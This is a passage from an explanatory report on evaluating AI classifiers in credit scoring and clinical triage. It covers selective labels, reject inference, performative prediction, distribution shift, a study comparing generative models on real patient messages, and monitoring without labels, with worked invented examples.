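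Other lenders treat each transaction as a short phrase and a customer's history as a long text. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes nuFormer, a model built this way at Nubank, a digital bank in Latin America. It represents each transaction with one token each for the payment's direction, its size (in 21 ranges), the month, the day and the weekday, followed by the words of the description. This takes about a quarter as many tokens as writing everything out as text. The model first learns to predict the next token, as GPT does. Fine-tuning then turns it into a classifier that combines the history with 291 other facts about the customer, including credit-bureau scores, and outputs only a risk of default.

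nuFormer's AUC was 1.25% higher than that of Nubank's existing model, which would turn 0.800 into 0.810. That is three times the gain that Nubank's successful models usually need to make a real difference to the business. In a smaller test, two versions of Qwen, a general language model, scored about 0.4% below nuFormer. Much of that gap probably comes from the format, because plain text left room for only 24 transactions instead of 81, and nuFormer lost about as much when the researchers limited it to a similar number.

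Revolut, a digital bank, also used its own customers' data, and chose an encoder. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) trained it to fill in hidden parts of 24 billion events from 26 million users, including payments, trades, messages and taps in the app. After light fine-tuning, its AUC for predicting default within a year was 12.4% higher than that of Revolut's earlier model, and a measure combining precision and sensitivity across thresholds was 130% higher.

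Revolut (2026) advertises "2.3x higher accuracy" at identifying default risk. This figure appears to be the same 130% gain, and it is not accuracy in the usual sense. The researchers published only relative figures, so outsiders cannot tell how good either model is. *CADENCE* (2026) describes a similar model at Visa, trained on six billion card transactions.

| Model | Input | Reported AUC | Status |
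|---|---|---|---|
| LendNova | Credit-bureau records rewritten in English | 3.63% below the bureau score | Tested on records up to 2018, though the paper mentions a commercial deployment |
| nuFormer | Transactions and other customer data | 1.25% above the earlier model | In use for cards and loans |
| PRAGMA | Transactions, app use, messages and profile | 12.4% above the earlier model | Tested on historical data; its role in live credit decisions is unclear |

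Nubank is the clearest case of real use. In November 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Nubank Says AI Helped the Firm Boost Clients’ Credit-Card Limits* (2025) reported that AI had helped the bank raise limits for some customers in Brazil. By August 2026, Nubank was using nuFormer in production for credit cards in Brazil and Mexico and unsecured loans in Brazil, according to *Nu Holdings Ltd. Reports Second Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026). It was still testing nuFormer for Colombian cards and small-business lending.

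Nubank (2026) also credits the model with a 70% reduction in risk "for an equivalent population", without explaining how it matched the populations. Overdue loans rose slightly to 7.3% in the third quarter, according to The Rio Times' *Nubank Profit Hits Record US$1.1 Billion* (2026), but this is weak evidence against nuFormer because Nubank had deliberately expanded into riskier lending. Neither figure isolates the model's effect. Braithwaite and colleagues explain that defaults take too long to appear for the bank to test every version against a control group.

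The reported AUCs also cover only people who had credit to repay. In LendNova, someone who never opened a card has no label. Nubank wants to know whether a customer would default if it raised their limit, but it has direct evidence only for customers whose limits went up.

### How a wrong rejection hides itself

An invented lender has 1,000 applicants. As in the earlier lending example, approving a bad borrower costs five units and refusing a good one costs one, so the lender refuses anyone whose predicted chance of default is above 1/6. Its model is right about people with steady pay but badly overestimates the risk of people with irregular pay, such as freelancers.

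| Applicants | Predicted chance of default | Decision | Would default | Defaults the lender records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 with steady pay and low debts | 5% | Approve | 30 | 30 |
| 200 with steady pay and high debts | 25% | Refuse | 50 | None |
| 200 with irregular pay | 30% | Refuse | 16 | None |

The lender predicts that 5% of its borrowers will default, and 5% do, so its model looks perfectly calibrated. But only 8% of the applicants with irregular pay would have defaulted, so the lender should have approved them. For every 1,000 applicants, refusing them costs the lender 184 units in lost good business, while approving them would have cost 80 in defaults. The net loss of 104 units never appears in its accounts.

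If the model had been too optimistic about freelancers, the lender would have approved them, recorded their defaults and used those records to correct the model at the next retraining. When a model is too pessimistic about a group, the lender refuses them and never learns whether they would have repaid. More applicants do not help, because the lender refuses the new freelancers too. A better encoder may change the model's predictions about them, but the lender still cannot check those predictions.

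The selective labels problem arises when outcomes are recorded only for the people selected. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) attributes it to evaluation data that come from the same decision process people hope to improve. The problem also affects bail decisions, because a court cannot observe whether a detained defendant would have stayed out of trouble if released.

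A model can perform far worse than it appears to when outcomes are known only for the people selected. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that repeatedly selected borrowers with a credit model and retrained the model on those it had accepted. Judged on past borrowers, the model seemed to choose people with a default rate of only 1.4%. Among those it chose from a representative set of new applicants, the rate was 21%. The model used tables of applicant characteristics instead of text, but the missing outcomes would mislead an evaluation of an encoder just as badly.

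### Inferring the missing outcomes

Lenders have long guessed how rejected applicants would have repaid, a practice called reject inference. The simplest version assumes they would all have defaulted. Another uses the existing model to label each rejected applicant as good or bad, then adds those labels to the training data. For the invented lender, this would add 200 imaginary defaults by freelancers and reinforce the model's mistake. Parceling instead divides rejected applicants into bands by score and assumes a default rate for each band, which the lender can set higher than the rate among approved borrowers.

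Most of these methods assume that outcomes are missing at random. This means P(a | X, y) = P(a | X), where X is the recorded facts about an applicant, y is whether they would default, and a is approval. In other words, approved and rejected applicants with the same recorded facts would have defaulted equally often. The assumption fails if a loan officer rejects people because of something the database doesn't record, such as a worrying phone call.

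It holds for the invented lender, whose decisions depend only on the score. But the method also needs some approved applicants who resemble the rejected ones. The lender has never approved a freelancer, so giving more weight to unusual borrowers in the data cannot make up for the missing freelancers.

When officers use unrecorded information, a lender can try a Heckman model, which estimates the approval decision and the outcome together. The usual version depends on assumptions about the statistical form of the unrecorded influences. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, the Heckman model beat their own method only when officers overrode more than about 20% of the model's decisions.

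They also tested reject inference on real loans from the microlender Monedo, which had approved a random sample of applicants, so they could measure performance on the kind of people who apply. Ignoring rejected applicants gave an AUC of 0.798, and assuming that they would all default lowered it to 0.668. Their own method, which labels only a selection of the rejected applicants, reached 0.817, the best of the ten approaches, though they call the potential of reject inference "modest".

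Estimating a model's performance was more useful than trying to train a better one. When the researchers used only accepted borrowers, their AUC estimates had a typical error of 0.123. They then gave rejected applicants probable outcomes based on prior scores, drew many random sets of outcomes from those probabilities, and averaged the results, which reduced the error to 0.011. The estimates were less accurate when the prior scores were poor, but in the simulations they were still more accurate than estimates that ignored rejected applicants. The researchers estimate that the improved accuracy could raise profit by about 8% for a lender deciding how many people to approve.

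### Comparing lenient and strict officers

If some loan officers approve more people than others, the lenient ones will lend to some people the strict ones would have rejected, and the lender can then see whether those people repay. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) developed a method based on this idea, and Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied it to judges' bail decisions.

Suppose a lender randomly assigns 500 applicants to each of two officers. The lenient officer approves 400 people and the strict one approves 300, of whom 36 default. The lender takes the lenient officer's 400 borrowers, whose outcomes it knows, and removes the 100 that a model scores as riskiest. If 24 of the remaining 300 defaulted, the model did better than the strict officer at the same approval rate.

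The comparison assumes that the two officers received similar applicants, which is plausible because applicants were assigned at random. It can only test rules at least as strict as the more lenient officer, because no outcomes were recorded for the 100 people that officer refused. If both officers distrust freelancers and refuse them, the comparison can't show whether freelancers would have repaid. It also isn't possible at a lender that automates every decision, as Monedo did.

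### Approving a small random share

The surest way to learn how rejected applicants would behave is to approve some of them at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) calls the resulting sample the "acid test" of reject inference, but notes that it is very expensive because the lender has to make loans it would normally refuse.

The cost can be small. Suppose the invented lender approves a random 5% of the people it would otherwise refuse. After 10,000 applicants, it has lent to 100 freelancers and 100 people with high debts. About 8 of the freelancers default instead of the predicted 30. The true default rate for freelancers is therefore very likely between 4% and 15%, which is enough to justify approving them all.

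Lending to people with high debts costs 50 units more than refusing them, but lending to freelancers saves 52, so the experiment roughly breaks even. The lender then saves 104 units on every 1,000 later applicants. These numbers are favourable because the model was badly wrong about half of the people it refused. If it had been right about everyone, the experiment would only have lost money, and the lender cannot know beforehand which will happen.

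Random approval needs the fewest assumptions, but the lender has to stop staff from removing the applicants who worry them most, and sampling enough people from a small group may take years. It can also harm borrowers, since a loan they cannot repay leaves them with debts and a worse credit record. Small loans would limit this harm, though people may repay them more reliably than large ones.

### Bounding the answer

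A lender that will not experiment can at least use its records to calculate limits on the overall default rate. The invented lender knows that 30 of its 1,000 applicants defaulted, and it has no outcomes for 400. The overall rate is 3% if none of those 400 would have defaulted and 43% if all of them would have. The true rate is 9.6%. If the lender assumes that rejected applicants are at least as risky as approved ones, the lower limit rises to 5%, but the upper limit remains 43%.

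Bounds this wide can still settle some comparisons between lending rules. Liu, Molinari and Velez, in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (preliminary draft, October 2026), judge each rule by the error rate in one group, the error rate in another, and the size of a gap between the groups, such as the difference in their approval rates. One rule dominates another if it is no worse on any of these and better on at least one. The frontier consists of the rules that no other rule dominates.

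Missing outcomes make both the current rule's position and the frontier uncertain. Liu and colleagues therefore ask whether any possible values of the missing outcomes would put the current rule on the frontier. If none would, they can construct a single alternative rule that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This result applies when accuracy is measured by the plain error rate and fairness by the difference in approval rates.

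A lender can sometimes prove that a change would improve its decisions without knowing whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Suppose it approves 50 people from each of two equally large groups, all in a category where 60% default. Refusing them all cuts the errors in each group from 30 (people approved who default) to 20 (people refused who would have repaid), and leaves the difference in approval rates unchanged. Both results hold whatever the previously rejected applicants would have done.

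The method would not help the freelancers, because the invented lender's records are consistent with every freelancer defaulting, in which case refusing them is correct. An exact answer requires that outcomes be missing at random and that every kind of applicant have some chance of approval, the same conditions that reject inference needed. The researchers have not yet applied the method to real lending data. It may be most useful in legal disputes over whether an organisation could have used a less discriminatory rule, since a lender could no longer dismiss every alternative by pointing to missing data.

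### Scores that change what they predict

A refusal leaves an outcome unrecorded, but a score can also change the outcome itself. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) call this performative prediction. Let θ stand for a model and D(θ) for the data that result when people act on its scores. Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss on fixed data, but in performative prediction the relevant loss is that of θ on D(θ), so changing the model also changes the data used to evaluate it. A model is performatively stable if retraining on D(θ) produces the same model.

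A stable model can produce worse outcomes than another stable model. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default at an ordinary interest rate and 20% at a higher one, because the payments are harder to meet. If the model predicts 20%, the lender charges the higher rate and 20% default. If it predicts 10%, the lender charges the ordinary rate and 10% default. Both models are calibrated and stable, so retraining would not move the lender from one to the other, even though the first causes twice as many defaults.

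A worse version of this problem can occur in medicine. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer people with terminal cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours have shorter predicted survival but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from those who would benefit most.

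Here are some invented figures for 100 patients of each kind. The hospital used to treat everyone, and now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 60%:

| Tumour | Predicted survival | Survivors when everyone is treated | Survivors under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing | 50% | 50 | 30 |

Twenty more patients die under the new rule, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model was working better. If the hospital had treated only the fast-growing tumours instead, as many patients would have survived as before, half as many would have had side effects, and the AUC would have stayed at 0.60.

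In the simple setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, the meaning of a change in the AUC depends on what the hospital did before and whom it treats now:

| Earlier practice | New rule treats | A rising AUC means | A falling AUC means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat no one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Patients with good prospects | Benefit | Harm |
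| Treat everyone | Patients with good prospects | Harm | Benefit |

The top row shows the common case of a warning system. If doctors give an effective drug to people the model flags as at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have one. The model then looks less accurate because its warnings led to effective treatment, and a hospital might switch it off.

Calibration is more informative than the AUC here. After the radiotherapy rule changes, 30% of patients with fast-growing tumours survive, although the model predicted 50%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that changes who gets treated can stay calibrated only if the treatment does not affect the outcome for the patients whose treatment changed. They conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This conclusion is a little too strong, because withdrawing radiotherapy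 that does not prolong life would spare patients the side effects without changing survival.

Their proofs cover one yes-or-no patient characteristic and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They used no patient data, so they show that an accurate model can do this kind of harm, but not how often this happens. In their simulations, the harm occurred even without extreme treatment effects, and the AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. The starting point is also realistic, because doctors already use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer to avoid aggressive treatment for patients who are likely to do badly.

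### Why retraining can make the error permanent

A hospital that notices the poor calibration may retrain the model on recent data, as many guidelines recommend. The new model will predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. It will again be well calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, but those patients will be even further below the threshold for treatment.

The new data also contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so nobody could learn from them that radiotherapy used to help such patients. This is the selective labels problem again, with survival under treatment as the missing outcome. The hospital's older records still show that it did help, but developers often have good reasons to discard old data. Ostroukhov and colleagues, for example, limited PRAGMA's pretraining to 25 months partly because older events may reflect products and habits that no longer exist.

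A hospital can avoid this problem by recording which treatment each patient received and predicting survival both with and without it. Before relying on the model, the hospital can also give access to a random selection of doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider this randomized comparison the best test, and note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance instead.

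Testing a system's effect on outcomes can reveal differences that measures of accuracy miss. In a six-year randomised trial described in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, a data-driven advising programme at Georgia State University raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out suggested that it had little or no effect on their success.

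### When many lenders use the same model

A wrongly rejected applicant can normally try another lender. Suppose five lenders each reject 10% of good borrowers by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, all five reject 1 good borrower in 100,000. If they all use the same model and threshold, all five reject 10,000 in 100,000. Each lender is equally accurate in both cases, so an audit of any one of them would miss the difference.

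Repeated rejection also removes a source of evidence. The labels in LendNova come from a credit bureau, which collects repayment records from many lenders. If one lender approves freelancers, the bureau's records will show that they repay, and other lenders can learn from this. If every lender rejects them, the bureau gets no such records, and freelancers can't build the repayment history that might get them approved next time.

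Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that when several firms adopt the same algorithm, they can make worse choices overall than if each had used a less accurate method of its own. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that models trained on the same data reliably concentrated their failures on the same people. They also found that sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. This is more reassuring for lenders that fine-tune the same encoder on their own records than for lenders that buy a finished score.

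However, a shared model may reject fewer good borrowers if it is much more accurate than the models lenders could build themselves. Peng and Garg (2024) found in a theoretical study that shared evaluation can be fairer to people who can submit only a few applications, because applying more often gives others fewer extra chances of an error in their favour. A lender with lower losses from default could also set its threshold for the shared score at 0.35, approve the freelancers and supply the missing evidence to everyone.

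The newest models could make lenders' mistakes more varied or more alike. Nubank and Revolut train on their own customers' transactions, and Nubank's results gave it little reason to switch to a general language model. Lenders that do the same will probably make more varied mistakes than lenders that all rely on one bureau score. But Nubank's model, nuFormer, also takes bureau scores as an input, and a small lender without millions of transaction histories may have to buy its model from another company.

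None of these studies measured how many people in a real credit market are rejected by every lender because the lenders share a model. Regulators could start by linking applications across lenders and counting the people all of them refused, which no single lender can do with its own records. To find out how many of those refusals were mistakes, somebody would still have to lend to some of the people refused. A lender that did so would bear the losses alone, while its competitors could learn from credit bureau records for free, so lenders may need to share the cost.

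## When conditions differ from the training data

Developers build and test a classifier on old records, but clinics and lenders use it on new people. Even if a lender learned how its rejected applicants would have repaid, it would only know about last year's applicants. A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is later used on. Such a shift can make a well-aligned classifier misaligned even if nobody changes the model or its threshold.

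### Three ways a clinic's messages can change

Let x stand for the wording of a message and y for whether the message is urgent.

If a clinic trains its classifier on portal messages and then opens a text-message line, patients who used to write "I am having difficulty breathing" may now write "cant breathe good", which is just as urgent. The mix of wordings, P(x), has changed, but the chance that a given wording is urgent, P(y | x), has not. Statisticians call this covariate shift. It does no harm to a model that already interprets every wording correctly, but a real model may have learned little about wordings that were rare in its training data.

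When flu season ends, urgent messages become less common but may read much as they did before. If so, P(y) has changed and P(x | y) has not, which is label shift. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) uses the same definitions of covariate and label shift.

The same words can also come to imply something else. In 2019, a message about a lost sense of smell could usually wait. By April 2020 it suggested COVID-19, and the clinic needed to tell the patient to isolate that day. This is concept shift, a change in P(y | x) that a change in prevalence does not explain. A classifier could not have learned the new meaning from 2019 messages, however many it was trained on.

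Real changes usually combine these differences. For example, the text-message line might attract younger patients, who have fewer emergencies and write differently.

### Fewer emergencies, same classifier

Suppose the invented clinic's classifier keeps its sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.70 while urgent messages fall from 80 to 20 per 1,000:

| Per 1,000 messages | 80 urgent | 20 urgent |
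|---|---|---|
| Urgent messages flagged | 68 | 17 |
| False alarms | 276 | 294 |
| All flags | 344 | 311 |
| Precision | 20% | 5% |

The nurses have almost as many flags to read as before, but far fewer of the flagged messages are urgent. A nurse who spends three minutes on each flag used to find one urgent message every 15 minutes and now finds one every 55.

The AUC does not change, because the classifier still ranks urgent messages above others as often as it did. But its scores are now too high. The clinic can correct them by multiplying each message's odds by the ratio of the new odds of urgency to the old, which is (20/980)/(80/920), or about 0.23. A score of 0.50 then becomes 0.19. This correction is right only if urgent messages still read the same. If the remaining emergencies are the ones that are hard to recognise, sensitivity will fall too.

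### Real messages from Medicaid patients

Basu and colleagues ran the most direct test of message triage outside the usual research settings. Their 2,000 messages came from 1,679 Medicaid patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio between January 2023 and November 2025. Three physicians labelled each message without knowing what any system had predicted. They settled disagreements by majority vote, and a senior physician decided any that remained. The physicians initially agreed closely on whether a message contained a hazard (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They found 165 hazards.

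The researchers compared 13 systems. Seven were rules or trained models, including four versions of components from a decision-support system already in use. The other six were three generative models, each with and without labelled examples to consult. These are some of the results:

| System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 0.970 | 0.093 | 8.8% |
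| Classifier on sentence embeddings | 0.424 | 0.724 | 12.1% |
| Deployed system's action recommender | 0.424 | 0.802 | 16.2% |
| Deployed controller, set to maximise its reward | 0.933 | 0.088 | 8.4% |
| Deployed controller, tuned for sensitivity | 0.024 | 0.997 | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.321 | 0.863 | 17.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.297 | 0.871 | 17.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.018 | 0.995 | 23.1% |

The classifier built on sentence embeddings had the highest AUC, at only 0.606. Before the test, the researchers had set a target of 0.80 for both sensitivity and specificity for any system that would work without a clinician. They based this target on the trial of an autonomous device for detecting diabetic eye disease. No system met the target, nor did any of 217 ways of pooling the systems' answers or 156 ways of running one system after another. The highest specificity that any of these options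 reached with a sensitivity of at least 0.80 was 0.359.

The two rows for the deployed controller come from the same scores. The version tuned for sensitivity caught 4 of the 165 hazards, so the threshold its developers had chosen using other messages failed on these.

The trained systems' training messages came from the same network and years as the test messages, so distribution shift does not explain why the systems did badly. A shortage of examples is a more likely cause. The training set had 570 messages. If hazards were as common there as in the test, it contained about 47 hazards, spread over some 20 categories from overdoses to pregnancy complications.

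### What the best screens would save

Basu and colleagues also looked for systems that could screen messages before a clinician read them, and recommend two:

| Screen | Sensitivity | Alerts per 1,000 messages | Hazards missed per 1,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model with an adjusted threshold | 0.855 | 729 | 12 |
| Flag a message if at least two of the 13 systems flag it | 0.939 | 878 | 5 |

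These sensitivities are less impressive than they look, because flagging 729 of every 1,000 messages at random would catch 73% of hazards, and flagging 878 would catch 88%. The researchers also chose the word-frequency model's threshold using its results on the test messages, so the model would probably do a little worse on new ones.

Whether either screen is worth using depends on how much worse a missed hazard is than a false alarm. The deployed controller's training weighted a missed hazard 25 times as heavily. At that ratio, a clinician should read any message with more than a 1 in 26 (3.8%) chance of being a hazard. Hazards made up 4.4% of the messages one screen would leave unread and 4.1% for the other, so the clinic would do slightly better to read everything. These margins are small enough to be chance, but neither screen appears much better than reading everything.

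The systems could still help order the queue. At least seven of them flagged the same 120 messages, and 30 of those were hazards. A clinician who started there would find 18% of the hazards in the first 6% of the messages before reading the rest.

### From scripted to real messages

The generative models had also triaged 41 scenarios written by physicians. In one version of the test, each model received the eight most similar labelled messages from the researchers' collection of 1,280, chosen by comparing embeddings. The table gives the share of hazards each model caught:

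| Model | Scripted | Scripted, with examples | Real | Real, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.815 | 1.000 | 0.297 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.321 | 0.261 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.296 | 0.741 | 0.018 | 0.024 |

Given examples, Claude caught all 27 hazards in the scripted messages but missed 129 of the 165 in real messages. A hospital that tested it only on the scripted messages would have concluded that it missed nothing. With so few scripted hazards, its true sensitivity on them could be about 0.88 despite the perfect score, but its sensitivity on real messages was about 0.22, and that gap is far too wide to be chance.

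Part of the fall came from Claude flagging messages less readily. Its reported F1 score implies that, with examples, it flagged 6 of the 14 harmless scripted messages (43%), compared with only 8% of the harmless real ones. Claude was also worse at telling hazards from harmless messages, as the difference between its flag rates for the two fell from 57 percentage points on scripted messages to 14 on real ones.

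Basu and colleagues suggest that the models struggled with real patients' colloquialisms, abbreviations and unstated context. Their measurements support this only for colloquialisms, which appeared in 59% of real messages and 20% of scripted ones. Abbreviations and implicit references were less common in the real messages. A simpler explanation is that physicians who invent a scenario to illustrate a hazard make the hazard easy to find.

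GPT-5.5 caught 32% of hazards at a specificity of 0.863. The embedding classifier caught 33% at a specificity of 0.80 but only 13% at 0.90, so GPT-5.5 was probably the better of the two at its specificity. The results therefore do not show that generative models are worse than trained classifiers at this task.

The study tried only one kind of prompt and did not fine-tune an encoder or a generative model. Developers have since released stronger generative models, so its figures should not be used to judge current ones. The patients belonged to one care network and visited emergency departments about four times as often as adults on Medicaid generally do. Several of the researchers have ties to Waymark, which ran the care-management programme studied by Sheth and colleagues, and they still recommend the deployed controller as a first screen. But the results are not very favourable to the controller,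 which makes them easier to believe.

### The same model in another hospital or another year

Hospitals have much better evidence on readmission, because every discharge is eventually labelled as readmitted or not. NYUTron's AUC fell from 0.841 on a random sample from its training period to 0.802 on later notes. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, fine-tuned the same pretrained encoder on notes written at admission in four hospitals of one system. The AUC was 0.769 on a random test set and 0.736 on notes from the following six months.

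The average concealed a collapse at one hospital:

| Hospital | Notes for fine-tuning | AUC on later notes, shared model | AUC on later notes, model tuned on that hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 |

At Hospital 4, the shared model scored 0.709 on the random test but was barely better than chance on the later notes. A random test mixes old and recent notes in both training and testing, so it could not reveal the problem. Relying on it would also have led to the wrong remedy. When the researchers added similar notes from other hospitals to Hospital 4's own, the AUC rose to 0.748 on the random test but fell to 0.500 on later notes. Hospital 4 must have supplied few test notes, so the exact figures are uncertain.

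Patients over 60 supplied about half of the notes for fine-tuning, but the AUC for them on later notes was 0.648, compared with 0.808 for young adults, so too little data was not the only difficulty. A hospital with older patients should therefore expect a lower AUC than the system's average, even if it is otherwise typical.

A model's AUC can fall at a new hospital because the task is harder there, even if the model transfers well. Jiang and colleagues tested Lang1, their later text-generating model, on predicting readmissions at a Boston hospital. The version fine-tuned at NYU had an AUC of 0.77 on NYU's patients and 0.664 on Boston's. A version fine-tuned on the Boston records reached only 0.677 there. Most of the drop therefore came from the harder task, so it is more useful to compare a transferred model with one trained locally than with its own score at the original hospital.

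Models that use no text also perform worse when conditions differ from the training data. Carroll, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models*, tested three simple models from one children's hospital. The models' AUCs were 0.76, 0.84 and 0.79 on data from 2016 to 2018, but 0.65, 0.73 and 0.67 at the same hospital in 2019. The median AUCs at 47 other hospitals in 2019 were almost identical to the original hospital's that year, but one model's AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.74 between hospitals.

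These models' AUCs fell as much on data from a year later as on data from another hospital, which is suspicious. The researchers had fitted the models to the same 2016–2018 records that gave the high AUCs, so part of the fall may be due to overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in its own data. The calibration results are more troubling for anyone who wants to buy such a model. Each model was adequately calibrated at only three to nine of the 47 hospitals, so a threshold that enrols the right number of children at one hospital could enrol far too many at another.

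A model can still rank patients well on later data without retraining. In *Development and validation of dual-time-window readmission prediction models*, a Chinese model that used no text had an AUC of 0.81 on 22,079 patients from 2024 and 2025. However, its Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome, was 0.136, compared with 0.062 and 0.074 for its two versions on earlier data. Either its probabilities had become less accurate or readmission had become more common, which also raises the score. Calibration can worsen even when ranking does not, and *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025), a review of clinical prediction studies, reports that calibration commonly worsened over one to three years, though few of the studies followed a model for more than one year.

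### Does pretraining make a model more robust?

There is good reason to expect language models to handle distribution shift better than older methods. A clinic may have only a few thousand labelled messages, but its encoder was pretrained on billions of words. If "cant breathe good" never appears in the labelled messages, pretraining may still have given it an embedding close to that of "difficulty breathing", so that the classifier treats the two alike.

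Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked out where this argument holds. They began with a simple linear classifier that starts from pretrained weights w₀ and then trains on labelled data until its loss stops falling. They proved that its final weights are

w = w* + P⊥w₀,

where w* depends only on the labelled data and P⊥w₀ is the part of the pretrained weights that concerns features the labelled data never vary. Suppose that none of a clinic's labelled messages contains an emoji. Training then has no reason to change the weight on emojis, and the classifier keeps what it had from pretraining. But if "chemo" appears often in the labelled messages, and mostly in urgent ones, the labels decide its weight whatever pretraining had suggested. Pretraining can therefore help with inputs that are new, but not with misleading patterns in the labelled data.

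A fine-tuned encoder is far more complicated than this, so the researchers tested the idea on image classifiers. They measured effective robustness, which is how much better a model does on changed data than its performance on the original data would predict. This distinguishes a model that is robust to the change from one that is more accurate in general. Pretraining gave substantial effective robustness when the new images had an unfamiliar tint or were upside down. It gave almost none when the classes became more or less common, or when a tint that had matched the class in training no longer did.

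If the same holds for text, a pretrained encoder should help the clinic with its new text-message line but not with the end of the flu season. An encoder pretrained in 2018 could not have helped with the lost sense of smell, because the disease that caused it did not yet exist.

Tests on medical records support part of the case for pretraining. Jiang and colleagues found that pretraining raised Lang1's AUC for readmission by 7 points when all the labelled notes were available, and that larger models with more clinical text in their pretraining held up better over time. *The Foundational Capabilities of Large Language Models in Predicting Postoperative Risks* (2024) reports that pretrained models beat older text methods in two health systems. The researchers trained again on the second system's records, so this result shows that the method works in more than one place, but not that a model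 trained in one system would work in another without retraining.

When researchers do move a finished model, the results are much less impressive:

- *PULSE-ICU* (2025) describes an encoder pretrained on intensive-care records. Its average AUC on outside data was about 0.65 without local labels, and it improved quickly with a few.
- The model in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) gained 7.7 points from fine-tuning on Stanford emergency visits, which put it 3.8 points ahead of a conventional model trained there. Before fine-tuning, it must have been about 4 points behind.
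- *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) compares a text-based model with one that needs each hospital's data in matching columns. With a tenth of the new hospital's labels, neither was consistently better. The text-based model does save the work of matching the columns.

The result at Hospital 4 is the strongest evidence that pretraining is not enough. The encoder's AUC there fell to 0.512, even though its pretraining included notes from all four hospitals.

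Pretraining may be more valuable for helping a model learn from a small set of good labels. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained models to recognise blond hair in a collection of photographs where 24% of the women but only 2% of the men were blond. A pretrained model fine-tuned on just 64 images, in pairs that differed only in hair colour, was more robust than one fine-tuned on the whole collection. A clinic could write pairs of messages that differ only in what makes one urgent. It is uncertain whether this would work as well for text, since Steed and colleagues could not remove bias from a pretrained text classifier by balancing its training data.

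For now, a hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere should plan to label some of its own cases and train the model on them, as hospitals already do with the second version of Epic's sepsis model.

### What monitoring can detect without labels

A hospital waits 30 days to learn whether a patient was readmitted, and a lender may wait 18 months to learn whether a borrower defaulted. A clinic may never learn whether an unflagged message was urgent. Until labels arrive, the clinic can monitor only the messages and the classifier's scores.

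A clinic can monitor its messages by training a second classifier to tell last year's from this month's. This requires dates but no outcome labels. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a similar classifier to pick out the new images that looked unlike the old ones. If the AUC stays near 0.5, the classifier has found no change in the wording. A high AUC is harder to interpret, because a new greeting at the top of every message would produce one without affecting triage.

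Another measure is perplexity, which is how poorly an encoder predicts hidden words in a text. Rahman and colleagues found that median perplexity rose at every hospital, from between 2.1 and 2.4 on the random test to about 3.0 on later notes. On the later notes it was 3.01 at both Hospital 2 and Hospital 4, where the AUCs were 0.730 and 0.512. An alarm based on perplexity would have detected the change over time, but it would have gone off at every hospital without showing where the classifier was failing.

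Neither method, nor any other monitor of this kind, can detect pure concept shift. If patients write exactly as before and only the meaning of their words has changed, the messages and scores look the same. In practice, concept shift often has noticeable side effects. In 2020, for instance, a clinic would have seen a sudden increase in messages about smell.

The share of messages flagged is the easiest thing to monitor. If sensitivity and specificity have not changed, the clinic can even use it to estimate how many messages are urgent:

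share urgent = (share flagged + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

When the invented clinic's flags fall from 344 to 311 per 1,000, this gives an estimate of (0.311 + 0.70 − 1)/0.55, or 2%, which is correct if the flu season has ended. Even with 10,000 messages, noise could easily put the estimate off by 1.6 percentage points.

A worse problem is that the clinic would see the same 311 flags if emergencies were as common as ever and the classifier had begun to miss more than half of them. To distinguish the two, someone has to read messages that the classifier did not flag:

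| What has happened | Urgent per 1,000 | Urgent and flagged | All flags | Urgent messages expected in 200 unflagged ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
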